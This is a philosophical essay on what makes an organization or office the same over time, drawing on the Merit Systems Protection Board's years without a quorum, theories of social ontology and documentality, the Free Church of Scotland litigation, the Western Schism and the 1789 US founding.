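The US Merit Systems Protection Board decides appeals from federal employees whose agencies have fired or disciplined them. It has three seats and needs a quorum of two members to decide a case. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them.

The Merit Systems Protection Board lost its quorum on January 7, 2017, and did not regain one until March 4, 2022, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Lack of Quorum Period* (2024). It had one member for the first two years and none from March 1, 2019, until Raymond Limon and Tristan Leavitt took their oaths three years later.

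The staff kept working. Leavitt, then the Board's general counsel, carried out the chairman's executive functions under a continuity plan. Administrative judges, who hear cases first, kept issuing initial decisions under authority the Board had delegated long before. If neither side asked the Board to review an initial decision, it became the Board's final decision, so in law the Board made final decisions in 2020 even though it had no members.

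Without a quorum, the Board could not decide any petition for review. The clerk's office acknowledged petitions and could let people withdraw them, but the rest waited. The filing deadline still applied, so an employee who lost before an administrative judge in 2020 had 35 days to petition, even though the Board could not rule. By the time the quorum returned, 3,793 cases had piled up, according to the Board's *Lack of Quorum and the Inherited Inventory*. The new members took over these cases and had issued decisions in more than 3,400 of them by June 2024.

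The Board's members serve staggered seven-year terms. Each term runs, and the next one begins, even if nobody holds the seat. Leavitt joined in March 2022, and his term expired less than a year later. Cathy Harris took her oath in June 2022 for a term that ends on March 1, 2028, so it must have begun on March 1, 2021, when the Board had no members.

The Board's delegated powers also lasted after everyone who could have delegated them had gone, whereas a medieval English king's judges lost their authority when he died, and lawsuits stopped. This suggests that the Board's delegations came from the office and not from the people in it, but the new members did not rely on that principle alone. According to Ballotpedia's *Merit Systems Protection Board*, they ratified all earlier appointments of the Board's administrative law judges in March 2022, and a court later relied on this ratification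 when it declined to examine the judges' constitutional status further.

### Whether there was a Board in 2020

Ritchie's 2013 account gives the plainest answer, that there was no such group. On that account, a group exists only when every node in its structure has an occupant, and nobody occupies a node unless all the others are occupied too. If we read this strictly and give each judge a separate node, the nine-seat court stops existing whenever one judge dies, and the eight survivors stop being members until someone replaces the ninth.

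Ritchie can avoid this result by letting several people share a node, so a court could have a single node for judges, which nine people or eight can fill. She imagines a Senate that shrinks to one senator and then grows again, and leaves open whether it is the same Senate. Shared nodes would let the Merit Systems Protection Board survive until February 2019, when it had one member, but they do not explain how a board could survive with no members.

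#### The partly filled reply

Fine, unlike Ritchie, allows a group's structure to have empty nodes, provided that its principle still picks something out. This fits the Board in April 2025, when it again had only one member, Henry Kerner. Staff drafted decisions and Kerner could vote on them, but the Board could not issue them without a quorum (*FAQs Absence of Board Quorum*, 2025).

In 2020, all three members' nodes would have been empty, but Fine could still count the general counsel, the clerk, the administrative judges and the building as parts of the Board. All Souls College is partly its building, and his theory allows an agency to be partly its staff. In this sense the Board was never empty. Its own account uses "the Board" for the whole agency when describing how petitions were processed, and for the members when explaining that petitions could not be decided.

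The reply works for the agency but not for the three-seat body at the top. It can't work for an office with one seat, such as a bishopric, which is either filled or vacant. A diocese may have many staff while the bishopric is vacant, but none of them partly fills it.

#### The suspension reply

One could also say that the three-seat body stopped existing in 2019 and that the same body came back in 2022. Effingham accepts that groups can do this. This reply can explain more of the evidence than one might expect. Harris's term had to end in 2028 whenever she joined, so "her term began in 2021" may just be a way of working out when she must leave. The 35-day deadline applied to petitions sent to the clerk's office, which existed throughout.

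But anyone who says this has to explain why the body that came back in 2022 was the old Board and not a new one with the same name. The obvious explanation is that Congress had not repealed the statute that sets up the Board, and Limon and Leavitt took seats under it. Burazin would say that the office existed all along for the same reason, since there was still a norm for filling it. The two sides then agree on all the facts, and suspension seems to add only an unnecessary gap in the office's existence. The power to decide petitions for review was suspended in the sense that nobody could use it, but that doesn't imply that the office had ceased to exist.

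#### What the case adds to the accounts based on rules

Burazin's account fits the Board better than Ritchie's does, but the case also shows that someone can have many of an office's powers without holding it. Leavitt exercised the chairman's executive powers for three years without being chairman. From 2022 Harris exercised them as acting chairman, and she became chairman only in March 2024, after the Senate had confirmed her for that post. Leavitt lacked the title, which depends on the rules for choosing a holder, so an account of the office has to include those rules as well as the powers. Burazin includes them in his condition for vacancy, but not in his description of what an office consists of.

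Tichý's theory easily accounts for this with two functions. The function for "chairman of the Board" had no value in 2020 or 2023. The function for "person who carries out the chairman's executive functions" had Leavitt as its value in 2020 and Harris in 2023. The two functions are different offices in his sense, although only the first is an office in law.

### How an abstract office can begin and end

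Functions do not seem to be the kind of thing Congress can create. Congress created the Merit Systems Protection Board through the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, but the function that returns the Board's chairman at each time did not begin then, just as the function that doubles numbers did not begin when somebody first doubled one. The chairman function already existed in 1500, with no value for that year. If Congress abolished the Board tomorrow, the function would still exist, with no value from then on.

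This makes it hard to distinguish an empty office from one that no longer exists. In Kosterec's terms, the king of France is an intelligible office that happens to be vacant, and so was the chairmanship of the Board in 2020. But nobody is waiting for the king of France to decide an appeal, whereas people with petitions at the Board were waiting for a ruling and eventually had someone who could give it.

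Followers of Tichý have a partial answer, because their logic allows statements about offices as well as about their occupants. Being in legal force could be a property that the chairmanship has had since the Act took effect and that the throne of France has lost. Congress would then have only changed the legal standing of a function that had always existed. This is coherent, but what people did to bring the office into force would then explain its founding, and the function would not.

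The alternative is to deny that everything abstract is eternal. Amie Thomasson, who objected to Searle that some institutional things have no physical X, defended this idea for fictional characters in *Fiction and Metaphysics* (1999). Sherlock Holmes has no location, but he did not exist before Arthur Conan Doyle wrote about him, and he would cease to exist if every copy of the stories and every memory of them disappeared. Thomasson calls such things abstract artifacts, abstract because they have no location and artifacts because people made them. They depend on particular acts to begin and on something continuing, such as copies or memories, to last.

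Burazin gives the same sort of answer for offices, which he calls immaterial institutional artifacts. An office begins when people recognize the norms that create it and, he adds, when somebody first fills it and uses its powers. It lasts only as long as people keep recognizing those norms. On this view, the Board of 2020 was vacant because Americans still recognized the statute and its rules for appointing members. The French throne is not vacant in this sense, because the French no longer recognize any rule for filling it. *The Human Capital Ontology* makes the same point about ordinary jobs, adding that the employer must retain the position.

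Hansson Wahlberg's worry about thoughts that act at a distance is weaker against an office that has no location, because the thoughts have no distance to cross. When we say that the office began with a vote in Congress, we date it by an event in a particular place. Someone who still suspects that the office is a shared fiction can treat "the office exists" as shorthand for "people accept certain rules". That person would describe the Board's staff, deadlines and undecided cases in the same way as someone who thinks the office is real, so the Board's history cannot settle which of them is right.

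Change poses a more serious difficulty. If an office is a set of powers, as Burazin's description suggests, or a set of duties, as in *The Human Capital Ontology*, it can't gain or lose any, just as a set of judges can't gain or lose a judge. Yet Congress can give the Board a new kind of appeal to hear without replacing the Board. Burazin might reply that an office is a unity that has different powers at different times. But this is Fine's variable embodiment again, with powers in place of people, and we would still need to know which later set of powers belongs to the same office.

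The rules in force at a given moment do not determine whether the old Board still exists, because Congress could arrive at the same rules in two ways. It could amend the statute to give the Board two more seats, or it could abolish the Board and create a new one with five seats, as the legislature did when it replaced the nine-seat court. The resulting rules might be identical, but only the amendment would keep the old Board in existence. A new board would get the old one's undecided cases only if Congress had said so.

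## The view that recorded decisions make it the same organization

Whether the old Board survives a change in its statute depends on what Congress did. Similarly, Ferrario, Masolo and Porello (2018) claim in *Organisations and Variable Embodiments* that a formal organization's successive states belong to one organization because of the decisions that led from each state to the next.

They begin with Fine's theory of variable embodiment and compare the principle he left unspecified to a black box. In their example, a learned society, the International Association for Ontology and its Applications, has certain members and roles in 2010. By 2012 a new member, Amanda, has joined, and by 2016 the society has created the post of membership officer, which changes how its roles are related. The principle has to explain why all three arrangements belong to one society.

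On this view, an organization's rules permit some actions and not others at each moment, and each action has a definite result. Two successive states can belong to the same organization only if a permitted action leads from the earlier to the later.

### John, Paul and the presidency

Ferrario and colleagues illustrate this with a small model in the situation calculus, a logical notation for describing systems that change. A "situation" is a history, made up of a starting point, s0, and the actions that have happened since. If the organization performs action a in situation s, the new situation is do(a, s).

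The model contains only persons and roles, and only one thing about them can change, which is who plays which role. "plays(p, r, s)" means that person p plays role r in situation s. The organization can perform two kinds of action:

- enroll(p, r) puts p into role r. It is possible only if p does not already play r.
- unenroll(p, r) takes p out of role r. It is possible only if p plays r.

A further axiom fixes the effects of both:

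plays(p, r, do(a, s)) if and only if either a is enroll(p, r), or plays(p, r, s) and a is not unenroll(p, r)

Under the axiom, someone plays a role after an action if the action gave them the role, or if they already had it and the action didn't take it away. Without the axiom, the model would not determine whether appointing a treasurer also dismissed the secretary.

The worked example has two roles, Member and President, and John holds both at the start. The organization then makes Paul president and removes John from the presidency.

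| Situation | Action that led to it | Who plays what |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | none (the founding state) | John is member and president |
| s1 | enroll(Paul, President) | John is member and president, Paul is president |
| s2 | unenroll(John, President) | John is member, Paul is president |

Both actions were possible when the organization took them, since Paul was not president in s0 and John was president in s1. There are two presidents for a time because the model has no rule against it. Paul never becomes a member, because no rule requires a president to be one. A fuller model could add such rules as further conditions on the two actions.

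The next step is to match each situation with one of Fine's rigid embodiments, which are particular things in a particular relation. A person is a component of the organization if they play some role, and a role is a component if somebody plays it. The paper lists the components at s1 as John, Member and President, but that list fits s0. By the paper's own definition, Paul is also a component at s1. With Paul included, s1 and s2 have the same components, which are related differently only because John is no longer president at s2. The two rigid embodiments can belong to one organization because removing John as president leads from one to the other.

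The definition of a component works less well for vacancies. If the organization had removed John before choosing Paul, nobody would have been president in between, and by this definition the presidency would have dropped out of the organization until Paul took it. It seems better to count a role as a component for as long as the rules provide for it. Vacancies pose no problem for the history itself. If the nine-seat court's judges are all replaced over a weekend, the series contains nine removals followed by nine appointments.

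### Replacing the purpose and the rules

The same reasoning applies to much larger changes than a new president. Ferrario and colleagues point out that the learned society could abolish the post of secretary and have its councillors take turns doing the work. It could also switch from promoting research in ontology to promoting research in defeasible logic.

It could even change its rules for changing rules. Its statute lets a simple majority of those present make amendments at a meeting attended by at least three-quarters of the members. Such a meeting could require a unanimous vote for all future amendments, and later meetings would have to follow the new rule. After enough such changes, the society might have none of its original members, roles, purposes or rules, but it would still be the same society because the rules in force at each step permitted that step.

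This explains the Italian Parliament's survival more directly than Lasagni's flexibility margins do. The constitutional amendment that cut its seats was another action that the constitution then in force permitted.

Ferrario and colleagues are unsure about one case, in which a non-profit association becomes a limited company. They think that rules outside the organization, such as the law, entirely determine whether its members must dissolve the association and found a new body.

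### Same states, different decisions

An organization can often reach the same state by different routes. John's organization, for example, could have removed him before appointing Paul. Ferrario and colleagues think the route affects which organization it is, because organizations are agents that choose among the actions open to them. They therefore reject Fine's identity postulate, under which two variable embodiments are the same exactly when their principles are.

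Supporters of this view worry that if Fine's principle were only a table of dates and arrangements, like Effingham's timed lists, the postulate could make the town council and its licensing board one body, although they have made different decisions.

Fine can reasonably reply that two principles can differ even when they pick out the same things. "The oldest person in the room" and "the tallest person in the room" may both pick out Adams. Ferrario and colleagues themselves describe Fine's principles as conceptual, and *Towards an Understanding of the Principle of Variable Embodiments* gives three arguments against treating the principle as a mathematical function defined only by its inputs and outputs. If the council's principle refers to the council's decisions and the board's refers to the board's, the two principles are different and the postulate can still be true.

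Ferrario and colleagues suggest two ways of including the decisions. One is to count the decisions an organization takes at a time among its components at that time, and to let the principle exclude any next state that doesn't match them. The more radical way is to treat the organization as a pair:

⟨e0, [a1, …, an]⟩

Here e0 is the organization's state at its founding, and the rest is the complete list of its actions. For John and Paul, the pair would be ⟨John as member and president, [enroll Paul as president, unenroll John as president]⟩. Anyone who knows what each action does can work out every later state from this pair.

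The pair is a good way to record an organization's history, but it is hard to believe that the organization is the pair. A list can't gain an entry and remain the same list, so the pair must already contain every decision the organization will ever make. If the members had chosen someone other than Paul, the list would have been different, and so, apparently, would the organization. But people who opposed Paul wanted this organization to choose someone else. This is especially awkward for a theory that emphasizes an organization's freedom to decide.

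A more modest version says that the organization could have decided differently but could not have had a different founding. Brian Epstein, from whom Lasagni borrowed the notion of anchors, suggests something like this in *What are social groups?* (2017). He proposes that many groups, such as a senate, a corporate board or a sports team, are each formed by a particular action, and that having begun with that action is essential to the group. This would also distinguish two clubs founded by the same people on the same day with the same rules, because each had its own founding.

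### Steps that lead to a different organization

Two states belong to the same organization only if somebody actually took the action that led from one to the other, not merely if a permitted action would have done so. Suppose John is the only officer of a chess club on Monday, and on Tuesday a different chess club has John and Paul as its officers. Enrolling Paul would have turned the first club's state into the second's, but the first club never enrolled him. Ferrario and colleagues recognize this requirement when they say that an organization's next state depends on its decisions and the actions that follow.

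Some changes also happen without a decision, as when a judge dies and her seat becomes vacant. The model doesn't account for such changes, but it could be extended to include events, such as a death, that have an effect under the rules.

Courts raise a further difficulty because they usually don't appoint their own judges. The model leaves out who makes each decision and treats each one as an act of the whole organization. But a court's series of actions has to include acts by outsiders, such as a president who nominates a judge or a legislature that adds a seat.

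But once the acts of outsiders count, a legislature that abolishes a court and transfers its judges and cases to a new one has also taken an authorized step in the series. We would still say there were two courts. The series should therefore include only acts that continue the organization, not acts that close it and start another. Which kind an act is depends largely on its terms, such as whether the legislature voted that "the court shall have eleven judges" or that "the court is abolished". Years later, people usually learn which it was by reading a document.

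### Social objects as recorded acts

Ferrario and colleagues set aside the question of how an organization stores its history, but the Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris makes the stored record central. His book *Documentality* begins in a crowded passport office where the machine that issues queue numbers has broken. People have to remember who came first, and the queue causes trouble because their memories are unreliable and they all want to be served.

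Ferraris thinks that all social things depend on records, as an orderly queue depends on numbered tickets. He sums this up in the formula "Object = Written Act". By this he means that a social object is a recorded act involving at least two people. The record can be on paper, in a computer or only in people's memories, so the formula also covers acts that nobody wrote down.

Ferraris uses the formula to explain how countries and companies survive change. Warsaw was near Poland's northern border in 1772, roughly in the middle of the country in the 1920s, and is in the east today, because the borders have moved. He concludes that Poland's identity rests on treaties and other signed agreements, not on its territory. Fiat similarly carried on through its contracts, accounts and shares after the senator who led it in the 1930s died and its Lingotto factory became a museum, a hotel and a conference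 centre under another owner.

In *Collective intentionality or documentality?*, Ferraris (2015) changes "written" to "recorded" and supports the claim with a thought experiment. Destroying every document would not stop a hurricane, but if people lost every record of a financial crisis, including their memories, the crisis would disappear, and so would the rest of social reality. The example makes it plausible that debts and companies depend on some memory or record of them. It doesn't show that they are records, because one thing can depend on another without being the same thing, as fire depends on oxygen.

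### What documents do for corporations

Barry Smith, who objected to Searle that electronic money has no physical X, gives documents a large but more limited role. *How to Do Things with Documents* (Smith 2012) starts from the observation that a spoken promise is over in seconds, while the obligation can last for years. Memory is enough to keep the obligation going between neighbours, but in a large society witnesses die and strangers have to rely on one another, so people write commitments down.

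Smith's *Document Acts* (2014) cites the historian Michael Clanchy on how "to record" changed in thirteenth-century England from meaning to bear oral witness to meaning to produce a document.

In Smith's account, people create a corporation by completing and filing the right documents. They can attach later documents to earlier ones, forming an audit trail that others can inspect. A new director can read a contract signed before she was born and find out what the company still owes. A trail that started with the founding documents and included every later decision would be close to a written version of the pair ⟨e0, [a1, …, an]⟩.

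Smith doesn't think the corporation is made of these documents. He objects that the formula makes no sense taken literally, because the US Constitution is not made of "tiny oxidising heaps of ink marks on parchment", and adding up all the copies hardly helps. He considers a corporation a "quasi-abstract" entity, which has no physical parts but begins at a certain date and depends on people and documents, much like Thomasson's abstract artifacts.

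### Three claims about records

Someone who says that records make an organization the same over time could mean any of these:

- Records are evidence that today's organization is the one people founded long ago.
- The organization needs records in order to remain the same one.
- Being the same organization consists in having a certain series of records.

Davies (2014), in *What Documents Cannot Do*, says that documents are only evidence, and that they corroborate some social facts without creating social objects. For example, a British citizen who has never applied for a passport may be unable to prove their citizenship, but is still a citizen. Torrengo (2009), in *Documenti e intenzioni*, argues that social objects depend on documents and inscriptions for their existence and identity.

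Ferraris's formula suggests that social objects consist in recorded acts, but he doesn't always go that far. In *Documentality* he calls inscriptions necessary but not sufficient for a society, since a castaway can cut notches on a calendar while alone. But in *Constitutive Rules* he says that recordings and documents are sufficient to explain how and why the social world exists.

#### A lost charter

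Suppose a fire destroys the only copies of a town library society's charter and minute books. The next week the members meet as usual and elect a treasurer by a show of hands. Hardly anyone would call this a new society, so a society doesn't need its papers to remain the same one.

Ferraris can reply that the members' memories are records too, and that the society would end if they forgot it as well. This is plausible, but it changes the claim, because the society now needs people who know about it and may not need any documents. Davies adds that documents seemed a promising explanation of social life because several people can read and check them, which they can't do with a private trace in somebody's brain.

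The members also need to know only who belongs, who holds which post and how they make decisions, not the society's whole history. If the decisions themselves connect the society's earlier and later states, the committee's decision to fill a vacancy in 1931 still connects them, even if nobody remembers it or can prove it was made.

The fire does make it harder to prove that this is the society of 1890, which could matter if somebody had left it money in a will. Smith describes a much larger loss of evidence in the 2008 financial crisis. He reports the economist Hernando de Soto's argument that the crisis was mainly a failure of documentation, because investors could no longer trace certain securities back to the houses and land behind them. But the houses were still there, and borrowers still owed money on them.

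#### A forged minute book

Now suppose there was no fire, but a dishonest treasurer slipped a page into the minutes for 1985. The page described a vote that made his family permanent trustees of the society's building. No such vote took place. If the society's history were just its records, the treasurer would have changed that history by adding the page.

Ferraris can say that a forged page in the minute book doesn't count because it records no act. That is reasonable, but then whether a page is genuine depends on whether the members voted, which is a fact outside the book. Appealing to another document only postpones the problem. Davies points out that a marriage register is valid because the registrar had authority. A letter of appointment may show that authority, but the letter also has to be valid, so at some point the explanation has to mention what people did.

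Davies's example of a forgery is the Donation of Constantine, a text in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave the popes power over the western empire. It was circulating by the late eighth century, and a standard collection of church law included it around 1150. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that it was forged, partly by arguing that Constantine could not have done what it described. The Catholic Church lost a document that supported its claims, but it did not become a different church.

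Forgeries can still have lasting effects. If the society's members believe the false page for forty years, the treasurer's family may sign leases and collect rents that other people rely on. Whether long acceptance could make the family's position lawful is a separate question, which also comes up when organizations break their own amendment rules.

A weaker version of the "consists in" claim does better in both tests. Raspa (2012), in *Descrizione e critica del mondo sociale*, describes a social object as a hybrid with parts of different kinds, whose identity depends partly on its relations to other things. If the library society is such a hybrid, its papers can be among its parts, and it can survive losing them as Fine's organizations survive losing members. Something else must then explain why it is the same society afterwards, and the decision history is a better candidate than any remaining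 papers.

### Records that nobody honours

A more general objection is that records have no effect by themselves. French archives hold many documents about the royal succession, but none of them makes anyone king today. Smith grants that even in a society full of documents, everything depends on social agreements about who may complete them and what follows. Berto (2012), in *Buone scartoffie, cattive intenzioni*, points out that a document is more than a material object because it works as a sign. He doubts that anyone can explain how a sign refers to something without mentioning people's intentions, yet Ferraris's theory was meant to do without the collective intentions that Searle relied on. Perhaps, then, an organization stays the same because people go on accepting it, and the records make no difference.

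Epstein distinguishes the grounds of a social fact, which make it hold, from its anchors, which set up the conditions under which facts of that kind hold. Suppose that Paul is president of the library society because most of the members voted for him at a proper meeting. The vote is the ground of his presidency. The anchors might include the charter of 1890 and the members' long practice of following it, which explain why winning such a vote makes anyone president.

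Epstein thinks anchors also explain why groups of a certain kind persist as they do. He imagines ten people who share some property from April to June. Nobody has it over the summer, and eleven people have it from September to November. We can't tell from the property alone whether there was one group or two, because that depends on the kind of group. By the same reasoning, a court can survive a weekend with no members if people have set courts up to work that way, while a group of another kind might end as soon as it had none.

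With this distinction, one can accept much of the objection and still give records a role. Decisions and records would have no effect if people accepted no rules about them. But, as with Searle's statuses, accepting a general rule is enough, and nobody needs to have any attitude to a particular vote or its minute. Ferraris makes the related point that the Italian constitution is valid even when nobody is thinking about it. The library society might own its building today because of a 1931 resolution that everyone has forgotten.

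*Documentality* (Ferraris and Torrengo 2014) calls records of social acts the ground of social reality. In Epstein's terms, this is true only where the accepted rules make records a ground. British company law does this for some records and not others. Under the Companies Act 2006, someone who buys shares becomes a member of the company only when the company enters their name in its register of members, so the entry is part of what makes them a member. The signed minutes of a directors' meeting, by contrast, are only evidence of what the directors did. Even the register can be wrong, and a court can correct it if the company has entered or left out a name without good reason. To do that, the court has to look at what people agreed and did.

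## Splits, rival successors and broken rules

When a court corrects a company's register, nobody doubts which company it is or which rules govern it. Disputes are harder when two groups each claim to be the same earlier organization, or when people change an organization in a way its own rules forbid. The people, structure, rules and recorded decisions may then support different answers about whether a group is the same organization as before. Someone still has to decide who gets the money or whose orders count, so there is a historical record of which answer prevailed.

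Jansen (2007), in *The Diachronic Identity of Social Entities*, explains why two rival groups cannot both be identical with an earlier group. If they were, they would also be identical with each other, and so would be one group. By the same reasoning, a merged body cannot be identical with each of the two bodies that formed it, because those two would then have been one body all along.

### The Free Church of Scotland

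In 1843 about 470 ministers left the Church of Scotland, the country's official church, over state interference and the right of landowners to choose parish ministers. They founded the Free Church. As Cranmer explains in *Christian Doctrine and Judicial Review*, they still believed that the state ought to support a national church, a doctrine called the Establishment Principle. They also kept the Westminster Confession, a Calvinist statement of faith from 1646, which includes the doctrine that God has already chosen who will be saved.

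By the 1890s most Free Church ministers wanted to unite with the United Presbyterians, who were less strict about the Confession and opposed any state church. In 1900 the Free Church's General Assembly, its governing body, voted for the union by a very large majority. Twenty-four of more than a thousand ministers protested, according to Papers Past's *The Free Church of Scotland*, a 1904 newspaper report. The majority left to form the United Free Church, and the minority resolved to carry on as the true Assembly. When the minority arrived at the Assembly Hall the next day, they found the gates locked and two policemen on guard.

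The minority sued for all the property of the old Free Church, which *The Ecclesiastical Situation in Scotland* put at "a few millions". They lost twice in the Scottish courts and appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. One judge died before the court ruled, so seven judges reheard the appeal from the beginning. On August 1, 1904, in the case usually called *Bannatyne v Overtoun*, they decided by five to two that everything belonged to the minority.

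#### The judges' reasons

The Lord Chancellor, Lord Halsbury, treated the case as one about trusts. People had given money to support a church with certain beliefs. Members could change their beliefs as they liked, he said, but "their successors have no right to change the object endowed". He found that the two churches still disagreed and had only made their official statements vague enough for both to sign.

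The majority replied that they had followed the Barrier Act of 1697, which required the Assembly to get the consent of most presbyteries, the church's regional councils, before changing its constitution. Lord Davey answered that the Act regulated whatever powers the Assembly had and gave it no new ones. Lord Alverstone accepted that the Assembly could alter doctrine, but not that it could "subvert or destroy" the church's fundamental principles. Lord Macnaghten, dissenting, asked whether the founders had really made a church incapable of growth, "a dead branch and not a living Church".

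#### What each view implies

If an organization is its people, the majority has the better claim, since nearly all the Free Church's ministers went into the union. But all the United Presbyterians joined too, so the same reasoning would make the United Free Church identical with both earlier churches, which Jansen's argument rules out. The majority could claim that only the larger partner survives a merger, but they had presented the union as two churches joining, not one absorbing the other. They had a stronger case in claiming to be the Free Church's rightful successor, which Jansen distinguishes from being the same body. A successor can take over the rights and debts of a different body, as an heir does.

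Structure doesn't help much. Both sides had a general assembly above ministers and congregations, and the minority's version was merely very small.

Ferrario and colleagues hold that an organization's decisions connect its successive states, but they count only steps that the rules permit. Although the Assembly had voted for the union, five judges held that the rules did not permit it. The minority had rejected the union, so theirs was the only line of permitted steps left. On this reading, the decision-history view agrees with the result, as a view based on rules does. It could not have predicted the result, however, because it takes for granted which steps the rules allowed, and the judges were divided on that point.

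Halsbury also gave a different test. Speaking generally, he said, the identity of a church "must consist in the unity of its doctrines". On this test, a church persists through its doctrine rather than its authorized decisions, which raises a problem about an earlier split. In 1892 the Free Church had passed a Declaratory Act that softened the Confession's teaching on predestination. Three men left in protest in 1893 and founded the Free Presbyterian Church. After the 1904 judgment, a Free Presbyterian magazine argued that the judges' reasoning supported the Free Presbyterians, since the Declaratory Act had already abolished the Confession's authority. If unity of doctrine is what makes a church the same, the magazine had a point, because the 24 ministers had stayed for seven years after the three men left a church that had departed from its founding beliefs.

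The trust reasoning avoids this difficulty because it settles only who may use the money, but it also makes the outcome depend on what the founders wrote. The Spectator's *The Decision Against the United Free Church of Scotland* (1904) took the ruling to mean that a church cannot change its creed at will unless its deed reserves the power to do so. If so, one more sentence in the founding documents of 1843 might have given the majority all the property. By June 1905 the United Free Church had asserted such a power, a right to "alter, change, add to, or modify her constitution", according to the government's lawyer in a parliamentary debate printed in Hansard (1905).

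#### Parliament's correction

A Royal Commission found that the small Free Church could not carry out all the trusts it had won, and Parliament passed the *Churches (Scotland) Act 1905*. The Act created five commissioners to divide the property in whatever way seemed "fair and equitable", and no court could review their orders. The Act also set a numerical rule for local church buildings, reprinted in Reformed Books Online's *Churches (Scotland) Act, 1905*. The commissioners counted the people who had belonged to a congregation in October 1900, still lived in the district and now attended either church. If at least a third had gone to the Free Church, it got the building.

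This was a test of membership, though one generous to the minority, and it settled only the question of property. The Act refers throughout to the minority as "the Free Church" and to the majority as "the United Free Church", so Parliament did not change the judges' answer about identity. Henry Campbell-Bannerman, the opposition leader, said that he did not challenge the decision but that the law had departed from equity and common sense.

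The same legal approach later went against a breakaway group. In January 2000 the Free Church suspended 22 ministers, who withdrew and called themselves the Free Church of Scotland (Continuing). They claimed all the property, as Gau reports in *Recent Ecclesiastical Cases*. They accused the others of abandoning the principle of a right of "continued protest", but in 2005 the judge, Lady Paton, rejected their claim because she could not find that this principle was fundamental to the church.

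American courts are not allowed to use this approach. In a Georgia case, a jury found that a national church had substantially abandoned its original doctrines, so two local churches could leave with their property. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment prevents civil courts from weighing religious doctrine in this way, according to Justia's summary of the case. If a congregation splits 200 to 150, *Churches and the Free Exercise of Religion* recommends presuming that the majority is the congregation, unless its charter or the wider church's constitution provides otherwise. Under that rule the 24 Scottish ministers would have started at a disadvantage. Which group counts as the same church, at least for owning property, can therefore depend on which country's courts decide.

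### Two popes from 1378

The Western Schism, which began in 1378, was a dispute over an office that only one person could hold, unlike the Free Church dispute, in which an organization had divided.

Pope Gregory XI died in Rome in March 1378. Sixteen cardinals met in April to choose his successor, while a crowd outside demanded a Roman, or at least an Italian. They chose the archbishop of Bari, who became Urban VI, and for some weeks they treated him as pope. Urban turned out to be violent and abusive. Over the summer most of the cardinals left Rome and declared that they had voted in fear of the crowd. In September they elected one of themselves, Robert of Geneva, who became Clement VII and settled at Avignon. Alexander III, who issued *Quoniam abbas*, had required in 1179 that a candidate win two-thirds of the cardinals. Urban and Clement could both claim two-thirds, from almost the same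 electors.

France, Scotland and Castile recognized Clement, while England and most of Italy and Germany recognized Urban. Each pope had his own cardinals, courts and tax collectors, and the two sometimes named rival bishops to the same diocese. When either pope died, the cardinals on his side elected a replacement, so the split outlasted both men.

#### One office or two

Urban VI and Clement VII ran separate papal administrations, but their quarrel makes sense only if they were claiming the same office. Each said he was the only bishop of Rome and called the other an intruder. If there had been two offices, both men could have been rightful popes, just as the kings of France and England could both be kings.

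Five churches today each have a patriarch of Antioch, and all five trace their office to the early bishops of that city. Few people would now say that only one of the five is the true patriarch. If the lines of popes in Rome and Avignon had gone on for centuries, each with its own laws and followers, people might have come to speak of two papacies in the same way. That had not happened by 1417, because both sides still expected to reunite under one pope.

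Under Tichý's theory, either Urban, Clement or nobody was pope in October 1378, depending on the rules of election. If Urban's election was valid, there was no vacancy in September, so the cardinals could not elect anyone. If the crowd had frightened them so badly that their votes for him did not count, Urban had never been pope. The decision-history view gives the same result, since only a valid election could be the next permitted step after Gregory's death.

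Membership supports the opposite conclusion, at least for the college of cardinals. Nearly all of Gregory's cardinals ended up with Clement, and Urban had to create a new college. If the college is identified with its people, or with a chain of overlapping members, then the old college was the one in Avignon. Structure again does not distinguish the two sides, because each had a pope at the head of a college of cardinals.

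The question of whether the cardinals had voted freely in April may have had an answer, but nobody had the authority to give it. Canon lawyers held that no one could judge a pope, so a court would have had to assume that Urban might not be pope before it had the right to examine his election.

#### How the Schism ended

In 1409 cardinals from both sides met at Pisa, declared both popes deposed and elected a third. Neither of the others gave way, so there were now three popes. The Council of Constance ended the dispute. It deposed the Pisan pope, John XXIII, in May 1415. In July it let an envoy of the Roman pope, Gregory XII, formally summon it, although it had already been sitting for months, and then accepted Gregory's resignation. It deposed Benedict XIII, the pope of the Avignon line, in 1417, and Martin V was elected that November.

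The council did not need to rule on which election of 1378 had been valid, and it did not do so. If all three claimants had lost any claim they had, the office was vacant no matter which of them had held it, and a new election could fill it.

Later popes' names suggest that the Church mostly sided with the Roman popes. Clement VII (elected in 1523), Benedict XIII (1724) and John XXIII (1958) all reused numbers that rivals of the Roman popes had already taken. The practice was not consistent, however, since the pope elected in 1492 called himself Alexander VI, which counts the Alexander V elected at Pisa in 1409.

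### The United States in 1789

The founders of the United States knowingly took a step that the existing rules did not permit, whereas in the Free Church case the judges had to decide whether a step was permitted. Under Article XIII of the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that had joined the thirteen states since 1781, any change needed approval from Congress and "the legislatures of every State". In 1787 a convention that was supposed to propose revisions wrote a new Constitution instead. Its Article VII allowed it to take effect once special conventions in nine states had approved it, though only among those nine.

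New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify the Constitution in June 1788, and eleven states had ratified it when George Washington took his oath in April 1789. North Carolina joined that November. Rhode Island, which had not sent anyone to the convention, did not ratify until May 1790. James Madison admitted in *The Federalist*, the series of essays defending the Constitution, that the convention had departed from its instructions by not requiring all thirteen states to ratify. He thought it absurd to let one state block the other twelve.

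The United States survived on the member view, since it had almost the same states and the same people. It did not survive on a strict structural view, because a Congress with one chamber, in which each state had one vote, gave way to a Congress with two chambers, a president and national courts. Lasagni would allow a group to survive a change of structure that its founding documents permit, but Article XIII did not permit this one. The decision-history view has the same difficulty, because no permitted action led from the Congress of 1788 to the government of 1789. A defender could point out that the state legislatures had called the conventions and that all thirteen states had agreed by 1790, but by then the new government had been making laws for more than a year.

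Later practice followed the member view for the Union. In *Ware v. Hylton* (1796), the Supreme Court enforced the 1783 peace treaty with Britain, which the old Congress had made, against a Virginia law. In *Texas v. White* (1869), it described a single Union that began among the colonies, became "perpetual" under the Articles and "more perfect" under the Constitution. The Court treated the government differently. In *Owings v. Speed* (1820), it had to decide when the Constitution took effect, and Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "The new Government did not commence until the old Government expired." The Court thus recognized one Union and two successive governments, so some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whether the Union or the government is in question.

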